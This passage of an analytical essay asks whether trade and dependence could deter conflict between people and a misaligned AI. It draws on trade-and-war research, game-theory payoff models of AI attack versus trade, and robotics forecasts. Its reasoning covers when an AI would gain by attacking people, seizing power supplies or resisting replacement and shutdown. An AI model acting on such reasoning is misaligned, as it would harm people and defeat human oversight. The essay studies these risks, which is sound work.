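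Other factors had larger effects than trade. Making the less democratic state much more democratic reduced the risk by 86 percent, and giving one state overwhelming military superiority reduced it by 71 percent. Earlier work with different methods had found somewhat larger effects of trade. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett and Oneal, 1998) put the reduction at 38 percent when both the level of trade and its growth were higher, using data from 1950 to 1985.

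Katherine Barbieri (1996) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Economic Interdependence*. She examined the years 1870 to 1938, with 270 militarized disputes and 14 wars, and found that extensive trade ties made disputes more likely and had little effect on whether wars broke out. Roughly equal ties looked safer than unequal ones, but only at modest levels of trade.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each side measures dependence. Barbieri looked at a partner's share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett looked at trade as a share of the whole economy. If two countries sell half their exports to each other, but exports make up only 2 percent of what they produce, they are closely tied by Barbieri's measure but hardly depend on each other by Oneal and Russett's. Oneal and Russett's measure seems better for this question, since a government deciding whether to fight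 would care about how much it would lose. Barbieri's period also ends before the Cold War, when much of the world's trade was among American allies who had other reasons not to fight each other.

In *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, Ward, Siverson and Cao allowed for connections between disputes involving different pairs of states, and tested how well the usual statistical models predicted cases that weren't used to build them. They concluded that the familiar results on trade, democracy and international organizations suffered from overfitting, meaning that the models partly described accidents in the data. Waltz is also skeptical, but because he thinks interdependence is more an effect of peace than a cause of it. He points out that the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up even though their parts were far more tightly joined than any two countries.

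There is some evidence that trade makes conflict a little less likely on average, but it tells us little about humans and AI systems. No state in these studies would have stopped functioning within days of losing a trading partner, so the data don't cover dependence of that kind. Oneal and Russett also count only the dependence of the less dependent side, so a helpless AI system and people who could easily do without it would score close to zero. By this measure, peace would become more likely as people came to rely on AI systems, although the same reliance would weaken people's bargaining position.

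### Japan's oil in 1941

Oneal and Russett's figures cover past trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks governments care more about the trade they expect. In a 1996 article and the book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that a dependent state has good reason to keep the peace if it expects its supplies to continue. If it expects to lose them, it also expects to grow weaker, and it may fight while it still can. High dependence can therefore make either peace or war more likely. Copeland supports the theory with a study of 40 periods of conflict among major powers between 1790 and 1991.

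Japan is his best-known case. In 1941 Japan imported nearly all of its oil, about four-fifths from the United States. It had been fighting in China for four years, and in July its troops moved into southern Indochina. The American government froze Japanese assets, and officials then refused to release money for oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies, Japan's other main source of oil, also cut off trade. The chief of the Japanese naval staff told the emperor that the navy's oil would last two years, or a year and a half in a war. Each month of negotiation used up oil that Japan would need to fight. In December Japan attacked the United States, Britain and the Dutch colonies.

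The timing fits Copeland's theory well. Japan had depended on American oil for years without attacking the United States, and it attacked within five months of losing that oil. But the embargo was a response to Japan's expansion, and Japan could probably have recovered the oil by giving up enough of its conquests. The United States had plenty of leverage, but its demands, which came to include withdrawal from China, were more than Japan's leaders would accept, even though several of them doubted that Japan could win a long war.

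An AI system that lost its electricity would have hours or days to respond and could do little unless it had already prepared. A ban on new chips would put it in a position closer to Japan's. Its stock of working chips would shrink over several years, while people kept building weapons and defenses. By Copeland's reasoning, the chip ban is more dangerous than the power cut because it gives the system both a reason to fight and enough time to prepare.

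Japan's leaders could reasonably have believed that their oil would keep coming if Japan stayed out of Indochina, but a misaligned AI system might expect to lose its supplies however well it behaved. AI companies routinely replace old models, and they would certainly want to replace one that turned out to have the wrong goals. If the system expected this, a threat to cut off its power would do little to restrain it unless people could also credibly promise to keep the power on.

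Seizing the supply was a realistic option for Japan, but it would not be for an AI system without robots. In early 1942 Japan captured the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and sent its own oil workers to repair them. Production recovered faster than many had expected. American submarines then sank so many tankers that by 1945 hardly any of the oil was reaching Japan. An AI system that captured a power station would have no workers of its own to send, and people would still control most of the roads, pipelines and cables leading to the station.

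### Chips and rare earths

The United States and China have recently shown how two rivals behave when each controls something the other needs. The United States had restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022 to slow China's progress in AI and weapons. In April 2025, after President Trump imposed high tariffs on Chinese goods, China began restricting exports of rare earths. Within weeks, Ford had temporarily closed a factory for lack of rare-earth magnets, and the missile maker Raytheon was searching for another source of a mineral it needed. The United States agreed to reduce the tariffs, and China suspended its export restrictions.

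A few months later, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules. China responded with a plan to control worldwide sales of products containing its rare earths. According to Fishman, the United States withdrew its new rules and began to ease its limits on sales of Nvidia's advanced AI chips.

China could do this because it earned so little from the trade, about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by US government researchers that losing 30 percent of the American supply of one of these metals, neodymium, would reduce American GDP by more than $600 billion. That estimate depends on how quickly manufacturers could adapt, and the real loss might be much smaller, but even a tenth of $600 billion would far exceed what China gave up.

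Both countries then tried to reduce their dependence, roughly as Waltz would expect. In early 2026 US Vice President JD Vance met ministers from more than 50 countries to discuss other sources of critical minerals, and the United States proposed a trading zone with guaranteed minimum prices. China had already started with payments. After seeing the United States punish Russia through the financial system in 2014, it launched its own system in 2015 for settling payments in its currency. That system now connects about 1,700 institutions. Fishman thinks neither country needs to replace the other's supplies entirely, because a second source that could grow quickly in a crisis would remove most of the danger.

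American officials also disagreed about what to do with their own advantage. Some wanted to withhold chips to keep China weak. Others, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to sell China enough chips to get it "addicted." Fishman points out that these policies serve different purposes. To deter an attack, a country should let its rival become dependent and save the threat of a cutoff for a crisis, but to weaken its rival, it should cut off supply at once. Each time a country uses this power, the target and everyone watching also learn to look for other suppliers.

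People would face a similar choice over a misaligned AI system that they could not switch off. They could sell it electricity and chips and hope that the fear of losing them kept it cooperative, or they could try to cut off its supply. Selling works only while the system cannot use what it buys to become independent, and cutting off its supply gives it a reason to act early.

The comparison has limits. The United States and China are like units in Waltz's sense, with their own mines, engineers and armies, which helps explain why each responded by trying to do more for itself. An AI system would have the same incentive but would depend on others to do the mining. The two countries also kept arming against each other while they bargained over magnets and chips. Their need for each other's goods led to several trade truces but did not end their military rivalry.

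The closest parallel is in the sellers' incentives. Nvidia argued publicly against limits on its sales to China because it stood to lose a very large market. Chip makers and utilities would have the same reason to keep supplying AI systems that paid their bills, and businesses that relied on the systems' work would probably support continued sales.

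## Whether mutual need would make trade better than attack

A company that expects more orders from a customer has a reason not to cheat that customer now. Salib and Goldstein think the same incentive could keep people and misaligned AI systems from trying to destroy each other, provided the law lets AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. They model this as a two-player game, first without trade and then with it.

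### The game without trade

Each side chooses once whether to attack the other or ignore it, without knowing what the other will do. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
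| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If people ignore the AI, it gets 3,000 by ignoring them and 5,000 by attacking. If people attack, it gets nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by attacking. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and people face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone.

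Salib and Goldstein made up the numbers, but they based the order of the numbers on assumptions about war. They assume that a successful attacker takes resources the loser would have used, and that fighting destroys some of those resources, with more destroyed when both sides attack. They also assume that a side does better by attacking than by being attacked.

They treat every attack as all-out, because a limited attack invites retaliation. An AI that killed only the executive who planned to shut it down would soon face retaliation from many more people. The company that owns a misaligned AI has little incentive to be careful, since it keeps the benefit of replacing the system while everyone shares the risk that it fights back.

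People could try to end the dilemma by promising to treat AI systems better, for example by never deleting them. In the model, this moves some of the payoff from people to an AI that obeys them. The AI must end up with more than 1,000, or it would rather fight, and people must keep more than 3,000, or they would rather leave it alone. If people start with 5,000, they can give up 1,500 and satisfy both conditions. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because even giving up 1,000 leaves people with 2,999. People would also be tempted to break the promise later, since keeping it lowers their payoff every time.

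### What an AI could do with what it seized

The payoff of 5,000 applies only if the attacker can use everything it captures. An AI that seized every data center but lost the people who run the power grid would soon have very little it could use. The following extension accounts for this, as an illustration that is not part of Salib and Goldstein's article.

Let *d* be the share of the prize that an AI could use without people. It is 0 if the servers would stop without people, making the prize worthless, and 1 if the AI needs nobody. Attacking a passive humanity then yields 5,000*d*, which is less than the 3,000 from peace whenever *d* is below 0.6.

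In this version, peace requires people to keep supplying the AI with electricity as well as refrain from attacking it, because an AI they merely ignored would run out. The figure of 3,000 now depends on people doing both.

Suppose people had come to rely on AI so heavily that they, too, could use less than 0.6 of what they seized. Neither side would then gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, so both holding back would be an equilibrium. Mutual attack would still be an equilibrium too, because an AI that can use only the share *d* of whatever survives a war gets 1,000*d* by fighting back (100 even at *d* = 0.1) and nothing by staying passive.

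Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare instead.

How much the AI would have to trust people depends on *d*. If it thinks they will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 3,000*p* from holding back and 5,000*dp* + 1,000*d*(1 − *p*) from attacking. Holding back is better when

*p* > *d* / (3 − 4*d*).

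At *d* = 0.5, the AI has to think it more likely than not that people will hold back. At *d* = 0.1, a 4 percent chance is enough, because the AI would gain so little by fighting.

Today, however, AI systems depend on people much more than people depend on them. People who shut down a misaligned AI would still have the data centers and the staff, and could run a better model on the same chips. If people can use the whole prize, attacking gives them a higher payoff whatever the AI does. The AI can predict this, so it fights back for a payoff of 1,000*d*, and mutual attack is again the only equilibrium, even if the AI could use only a tenth of what it seized. An AI's need for people therefore isn't enough to produce peace in this game, because people also need a reason to hold back.

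### A contract worth 3 a round

Trade might give humans and AI systems a reason not to attack each other. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6, while the seller would get only 1 from keeping them. At a price of 3, each gets 3. But a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods also gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the two don't trade and get 1 each. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and legal costs, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain.

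Salib and Goldstein reject the most obvious contract between people and an AI, an agreement not to attack each other, because no court could enforce it. If the AI broke the agreement and won, there might be no courts left, or anyone to bring a case. They propose ordinary contracts instead, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use however it likes. If either side broke a contract like this, the courts would still be there to enforce it.

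An attack can win one side 5,000 but ends the game, while a contract earns each side 3 and can be followed by another in the next round. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. Trade can overtake attack because it creates value. If the two sides trade for long enough, their combined total passes 10,000 and keeps growing, compared with 6,000 if they ignore each other.

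The figure of 1,667 depends on an odd rule in the article's model: a side that attacks gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. The rule matters most in the article's appendix, which works through a three-round game. There, each round of honest trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10, so three rounds of trade bring 12 and beat an attack. But if a side could keep the 8 it had earned from two rounds of trade and then seize 10 more, it would finish with 18, so it would attack in the last round. The other side would expect this and attack in the round before, and the same reasoning would move the attack back to the first round.

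Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem in the long game by assuming that it has no fixed last round. That seems reasonable, since nobody would know in advance which trade was the last. The assumption also makes what either side has already earned irrelevant to whether it should attack. At any point, each side should compare what it could seize now with what it expects to gain from all future trade.

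### How long trade would have to last

Future trade is worth less than the same trade today, because people and AI systems may be impatient and because something may end the relationship. Economists express this with a discount factor, the value now of receiving 1 in the next round. If the factor is *δ*, endless trade is worth

3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*).

This is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994.

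Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting. They say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needed more rounds to come out ahead. This is true only when the discount factor is above the threshold. With a factor of 0.9995, the total value of trade passes 5,000 after about 3,600 rounds. But with a factor of 0.999, all future trade is worth 3,000 in total, so it can never reach 5,000, however many rounds are added.

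How demanding a factor of 0.9994 is depends on how long a round lasts. In a podcast interview (Filan 2025, *44*), Salib describes the two sides as waking up each day and deciding whether to fight or trade. If a round is a day, a factor of 0.9994 means valuing a gain a year from now at about 80 percent of the same gain today. If a round is a month, the figure rises to more than 99 percent, and few people or companies value future gains that highly.

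The threshold is easier to interpret as a length of time. If each side is perfectly patient but there is a fixed chance every day that trade will end, trade is better than attack when the two sides expect trade to last more than 1,667 days, or about four and a half years. Dependence makes the required time much shorter because it reduces the prize.

| Share of the prize the AI can use (*d*) | Value of attacking | Discount factor needed | Expected days of trade needed |
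|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.9994 | 1,667 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 0.9988 | 834 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.994 | 167 |

In one hypothetical case, an AI expects trade worth about 1,100 and expects its developer to replace it in about a year. Attacking would be better for the AI if it could use everything it seized, but trading would be better if it could use only a tenth. The AI faces replacement in both cases, but its dependence changes which option is better.

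The table doesn't apply to people, whose threshold stays at 0.9994 however dependent the AI is, unless they have come to need it too. They may not even lose the gains from trade by shutting one AI down, since they could trade with another or own its replacement. AI companies usually replace their models well within four and a half years. People are therefore more likely than the AI to find that trade with a particular misaligned system isn't worth continuing.

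These thresholds also assume that the attacker enjoys the prize all at once. Captured data centers would be useful over many years, so discounting would reduce their value as well as the value of trade. Patience matters less in this version, but dependence still matters a great deal. Suppose seized resources gave an AI 4 in every round and trade gave it 3. Attacking would then be better however patient the AI was. If the AI could use only half of what it seized, it would get 2 a round, and trade would be better at any discount factor.

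### Who would enforce the contracts

A realist would object that contracts need courts, and courts need a government strong enough to enforce their rulings. If AI systems could sue and be sued, they would live under a legal order much as Kansas does, and it would be no surprise if they specialized and traded. On this view, Salib and Goldstein have proposed a way to end anarchy but haven't shown that unlike units would trade under it.

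Salib and Goldstein point out that AI companies are already subject to domestic law, and they also answer that law coordinates people who would not act alone. A judge who personally favored AI contracts would still not enforce one while the law treated the AI as property, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete model its own bank account unless the law requires it.

They also answer the objection that law cannot change the underlying incentives. Their game with repeated trade is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual attack are both equilibria, so each side needs some reason to expect the other to cooperate. Legal rights could provide that reason, particularly if people granted them while AI systems were still weak. People could take everything a weak system produced, so by giving it a share they would give up something to show that they meant to cooperate.

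This is a good reason to think that law would help, but it only partly answers the realist. Salib and Goldstein themselves compare the lack of a guarantee against all-out attack to the anarchy between states. Under their proposal, law would govern trades of vaccines for computing time, but nobody above the parties would ensure that the legal order itself survived. The courts would also belong to the human side. An AI would have to believe that a human judge would order a human company to hand over its computing time, and that a human legislature would not repeal the law once humans had the vaccine.

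Salib and Goldstein reply that people would give up profitable trade if they taxed AI systems so heavily that the systems' property rights became worthless. They point out that few governments do this to foreign companies. But governments do sometimes take foreign property. Iran nationalized the successor of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1951, after the company had pumped Iranian oil under contract for four decades.

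Courts may matter less for small trades than the article suggests. Suppose the same two sides trade repeatedly without a court, and each will stop trading for good if the other cheats. A cheat gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, while an honest trader gets 3 in every round. Honesty is better whenever the discount factor is at least 0.5. In every case in the table above, a side patient enough to choose trade over attack has a discount factor far above 0.5. An AI that traded an hour of work for each hour of electricity would therefore have little reason to cheat, even without a court. The Han and the Xiongnu kept their border markets open under roughly these conditions.

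Filan raises a similar point with Salib. Filan's phone had been stolen in Britain, and suing over it would have cost more than the phone was worth. Most everyday purchases are also too small to go to court over, yet companies mostly deliver what they sell because they care about their reputations. Salib agrees that reputation matters a lot but thinks it relies on law. It works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and a company like Apple could not operate if it had no legal recourse when someone emptied its bank accounts. An AI currently has no such recourse, and if it earned digital coins, they would legally belong to the company that owned it.

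Salib's reply is convincing for large transactions between strangers. A chip factory takes years to build, and a customer that took delivery without paying would gain far more than it could lose from one canceled order. Such purchases are also the ones that would help an AI run without people. Without courts, trade would therefore be easiest in goods that keep an AI dependent on people, such as electricity, and hardest in goods that could make it independent.

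### Whether people would have anything to sell

All of this assumes that people can offer an AI something worth 3 a round. They own resources that an AI would want, but once they have sold those, they have only their labor to offer. Trade would not necessarily end even if AI systems became better than people at every job.

Economists have a standard reason to doubt this. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. That $500 is Alice's opportunity cost, the value of what she would give up by doing the return herself. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because her opportunity cost is lower, even though Alice is faster and so has an absolute advantage.

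Their AI version is a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It is better than people at maintaining servers, but steering a repair robot takes computing time away from finding primes. There are infinitely many primes, so it always has a better use for that time. It may therefore trade with people for server maintenance, perhaps offering a vaccine formula that takes it little computing to produce.

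The economist Noah Smith makes the case at more length in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor could produce only $200 by seeing the patient. Using the computing power on the patient would forgo $1,000, so the doctor should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that this effect would persist if AI became more plentiful, because a richer society would want more from its AI systems. That would raise the value of their best uses, and so the value lost by diverting them to lesser ones.

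Alice hires Betty because Alice's own time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so the argument needs something else to be scarce. Like Salib and Goldstein, Smith takes this to be computing power, which AI systems need but human bodies don't. If energy were the scarce input, the argument would fail, because people need energy too. An AI that was short of energy and more efficient than people would rather repair its own servers than use energy to keep a repair crew alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

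Horses are the usual warning that comparative advantage may not be enough protection. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their numbers collapsed because they took up urban land and human attention that had become more valuable for other uses. Noahpinion therefore favors legal limits on how much land and energy data centers can use. Such limits are sensible for a government that controls its data centers, but they offer less protection against an independent AI, which would obey them only if somebody could enforce them.

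### When copies are cheap

Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but people might still earn too little to live on. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued that human wages could fall below the minimum needed to stay alive if people had to compete with AI labor that could be copied cheaply.

In a made-up example, an AI with a robot does ten server repairs an hour and a person does one. The person needs to earn $4 an hour to pay for food, heat and shelter. Nobody will pay more for a human repair than for an AI repair, so the person can earn at most a tenth of what an hour of AI time costs.

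| | Value of an hour of AI time | Most a person can earn per hour | Cost of living per hour worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing is scarce | $1,000 | $100 | $4 |
| Copies are cheap | $20 | $2 | $4 |
| Computing is scarce, but AI demand has driven up energy and land prices | $1,000 | $100 | $150 |

Nobody's skill changes from one row to the next. When computing is scarce, an hour of AI time could have gone to something worth $1,000, so even a slow human repairer is useful. When anyone can start another copy and its robot for $20 an hour, competition lowers the value of an hour of AI time to $20, and the most a person can earn falls to $2. Repairing servers is still the person's best option, but it doesn't pay enough to buy food. In the last row the wage is excellent, but the person still can't afford to live, which is what happened to the horses.

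Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives the same ceiling formally. The model assumes that computing can do every kind of work and that its supply keeps growing. Wages then settle at or below the cost of the computing that could replace the worker, and labor's share of total income falls toward zero. The model also shows that comparative advantage does not require both sides to specialize completely, contrary to a common misunderstanding. When one side is much larger, it produces some of everything and its costs set the prices. If there were a million Alices, some of them would prepare tax returns, and Betty would have to match what they charged.

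Restrepo is nevertheless fairly optimistic about wages. If computing and labor are the only scarce inputs, average wages end up higher than before AI, because a group of people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo notes that this argument breaks down if they have to compete with AI for other scarce inputs, such as land. The argument also assumes that the zone would be safe, but a misaligned AI that could take the zone's land might not leave it to people who used it less productively.

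The evidence is mixed on which row is closest to reality. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. If the cost of repair work fell at that rate and the value of chip time stayed the same, the most a person could earn would fall from $100 an hour to under $8 in one year and about 60 cents in two. But repairing servers isn't like solving mathematics problems, and Smith would expect chip time to become more valuable as AI improved. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. The world has more than three billion workers, so computing still looks scarce, though the same chips could run billions of agents based on cheaper, more efficient models.

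Low wages need not make people poor if they have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, potentially below subsistence, but think most people would live very well on investments, pensions and government payments. Their example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive generous benefits. This answer requires people to own the AI systems. Independent systems would keep what they earned, so people would face the same competition for work with only their existing property and the taxes they could enforce to live on.

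Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a legal right to copy themselves. They also suggest forbidding AI systems to get better at some of the tasks where people still have an absolute advantage. These rules could keep human labor valuable, but they require much more than a court that settles contract disputes, because somebody would have to inspect what AI systems were running and stop them from making copies. That arrangement is much closer to hierarchy than to trade between independent parties.

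### Cheap labor that an AI cannot do without

An AI could still need its workers even if their wages were low. A city pays very little for a liter of water but would be uninhabitable without any. A wage likewise reflects the value of one more hour of work, whereas *d* reflects what an AI would have left if all the workers disappeared. Power-line technicians could be badly paid because there were plenty of them, but an AI that killed them all would still lose its electricity.

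Comparative advantage has the opposite weakness. It lasts even when *d* is 1, because an AI that could do every job might still save something by hiring people, but the saving may be too small to give it a reason for peace. In the row with cheap copies, a person who works 2,000 hours a year saves the AI at most $4,000 and uses $8,000 worth of food, energy and land. An AI that could take those resources would be $4,000 a year better off without that person, before counting the cost of the attack. In the row where computing is scarce and living is cheap, the same person saves the AI up to $200,000, so the AI could pay far more than $8,000 and still gain.

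The change from one situation to the other might be sudden. Noahpinion describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which human labor stays highly valuable as long as some essential task needs it, but wages drop abruptly when machines take over the last such task. If that is right, high wages would be poor evidence that people would stay necessary.

The losses from fighting could still deter an AI that no longer needed human labor, as they can deter the states in Powell's model. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could increase these losses with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, since losing the chips would probably harm an AI more than it would harm people. This might deter an AI, at least until it could rebuild the chip factories. But the system would keep the peace by threatening damage, much as nuclear-armed states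 do with each other now, rather than by offering anything the AI wanted to buy.

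## How robots could end the dependence, and how soon

An AI would need robots or other machines to do the physical work of rebuilding a chip factory without human help. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, adds that a self-sufficient AI population, one that could outlast humanity and keep growing, would have to find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones ran out. It would also have to survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

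The robots would also have to exist already. If people still built and maintained the power plants, an AI with the skills to do this work might run out of electricity before it could make enough robots to take over. Cotra's term covers what companies have built as well as what AI systems can do. She expects little time to pass between the two, since she doubts that regulation or habit would delay automation by more than a couple of years.

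### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that a sector of the economy could pass as machines took over its work. The sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce at least some output without people, *parity* when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

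Suppose people and AI systems together make 100 chips an hour, and people could make 40 without the AI systems. The AI systems reach adequacy when they could make even one chip an hour without people, parity when they could make more than 40, and supremacy when they could make more than 100.

By this standard, no major sector has reached adequacy. Farms would lose most of their output without tractors and combine harvesters, and all of it without people. Chess is past supremacy, since a person can't improve a chess program's play and may make it worse.

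In the bargaining formula, each side gets what it could make alone plus half the surplus. The two shares are therefore equal at parity, when AI systems and people could make the same amount alone, and the AI systems get more than half of the total once they could make more alone than people could.

An AI population that had only just reached adequacy would probably shrink. At Epoch AI's failure rate for the H100, about 16 percent of its chips would fail each year, so a population with 100,000 chips would need about 16,000 new ones a year. If its robots could make only 1,000 a year, the stock would fall until it leveled off at about 6,000, which is still enough to run many copies of a model.

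Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to the whole AI production stack. In 2026, she thought AI research was very close to adequacy, although a team of AI agents with no human researchers would probably get stuck within weeks. She expected research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could learn mining or chip making from much less data than present systems need. She thinks automating production would then mainly require putting them to work and building enough robots.

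Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, gives early 2031 and late 2034, though his second date is for a milestone that also requires AI systems to matter more than people in winning wars.

Adequacy has to come before parity, so Cotra's second date implies that AI systems will more likely than not be able to run production alone, at least barely, by mid-2032. This forecast is bolder than the one in *Self-sufficient AI*, which called self-sufficiency possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

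The gap between two median dates can also overstate the expected wait between the two milestones. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at remote work are about three and a half years apart. But if research parity comes before 2035, he expects the second milestone only about 1.75 years later. The medians are further apart because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and these chances add up to push the later median back.

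Some of the research forecast already looks reasonable. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August 2026, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. AI systems had also begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. Neither result required a robot, so they are much weaker evidence about production than about research.

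### Why Cotra and Lee differ by decades

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He also estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person to at least 100 million cheap, repairable ones. His median therefore puts that first robot roughly three decades or more away, and most of the disagreement is about how long this first step will take.

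Lee doubts that current robots have good enough hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can already dance, but they struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they have no such data for training robots. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the possibility that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, much as driverless cars add radar and laser sensors to cameras that are worse than human eyes.

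Cotra thinks the main problem is robots' control of their bodies, rather than the bodies themselves. Binder has some good evidence for this. Since the late 1940s people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material, and later to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In each case human control made skilled work possible with a crude hand. Lee partly agrees, since he thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. But operators mostly used remote arms where nobody could be present, so these cases don't show that such work is cheap.

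Robots are becoming more capable and less expensive. Binder reports that recent ones can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These tasks are still much easier than replacing a pump in a chip factory. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one.

Good control would help less with Lee's other worry, durability. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades, and it heals from minor injuries. A robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. If every robot needed a repair after a week of work, and each repair took another robot a day, a seventh of all robot labor would go into repairs. If each repair took a week, the robots would do nothing except repair each other. An AI population could survive on expensive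 robots, but not on robots that need as much repair work as they can do.

Lee's favorite example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well when he saw them at a university six years earlier, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, though he suspects repairs, human labor and low profits. This is decent evidence that useful robots can spread slowly through a market. It is weaker evidence about an AI trying to survive, because its robots would only have to do more work than it took to maintain them, even if they earned no profit.

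The last few tasks in a job may also take much longer to automate than the rest. About ten years ago the software in Waymo's driverless cars handled 99 percent of situations correctly, but predicting when it would reach 99.99 percent proved very hard. Lee expects similar trouble with logging, climbing telephone poles and pulling cables through crawl spaces. These jobs are spread across the world, so a few people in one place could not do them all. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many such tasks at about the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code from one broad set of training data.

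Lee and Cotra disagree less about tacit knowledge. Lee assumes that chip factories have already automated most routine work and need people mainly when something goes wrong, so replacing the remaining staff might not make a factory much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and trained workers are hard to find outside Taiwan. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he isn't sure robots would solve the shortage if the missing expertise has never been written down.

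Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make, and she would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics made no progress. Lee would watch the number of robots, their cost and how easy they are to repair, but he treats humanoids in particular as the warning sign. If robotics advanced quickly and companies still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that specialized machines were continuing to rely on people for the remaining tasks. Cotra would count any automation of the stack, humanoid or not. Her measure seems better for judging dependence, because an AI that no longer needed human miners would be less dependent even if the machines that replaced them weren't humanoid.

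Robots might not be the only way to end the dependence. Cotra thinks very capable AI systems could direct laboratory research into tiny, perhaps partly biological, machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He compares it to flight, where airplanes outdo birds in some ways but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

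### How many robots factories could make

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines how quickly factories could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It doesn't predict when robots will be able to do this. Denain and Rivière looked at current growth and at how production responded to past surges in demand, then worked out which factories and parts would be in short supply.

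| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 64,000 in 2026 and roughly 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Such purchases are also a problem for Lee's warning sign, because a humanoid bought for a trade fair doesn't replace any workers.

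The first delay would come from building factories. A Chinese company in a hurry can build one in six to nine months, but most Western companies need two years or more. Converting an existing car plant would take them six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 people and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000, so at first human workers would be making the robots that replace them.

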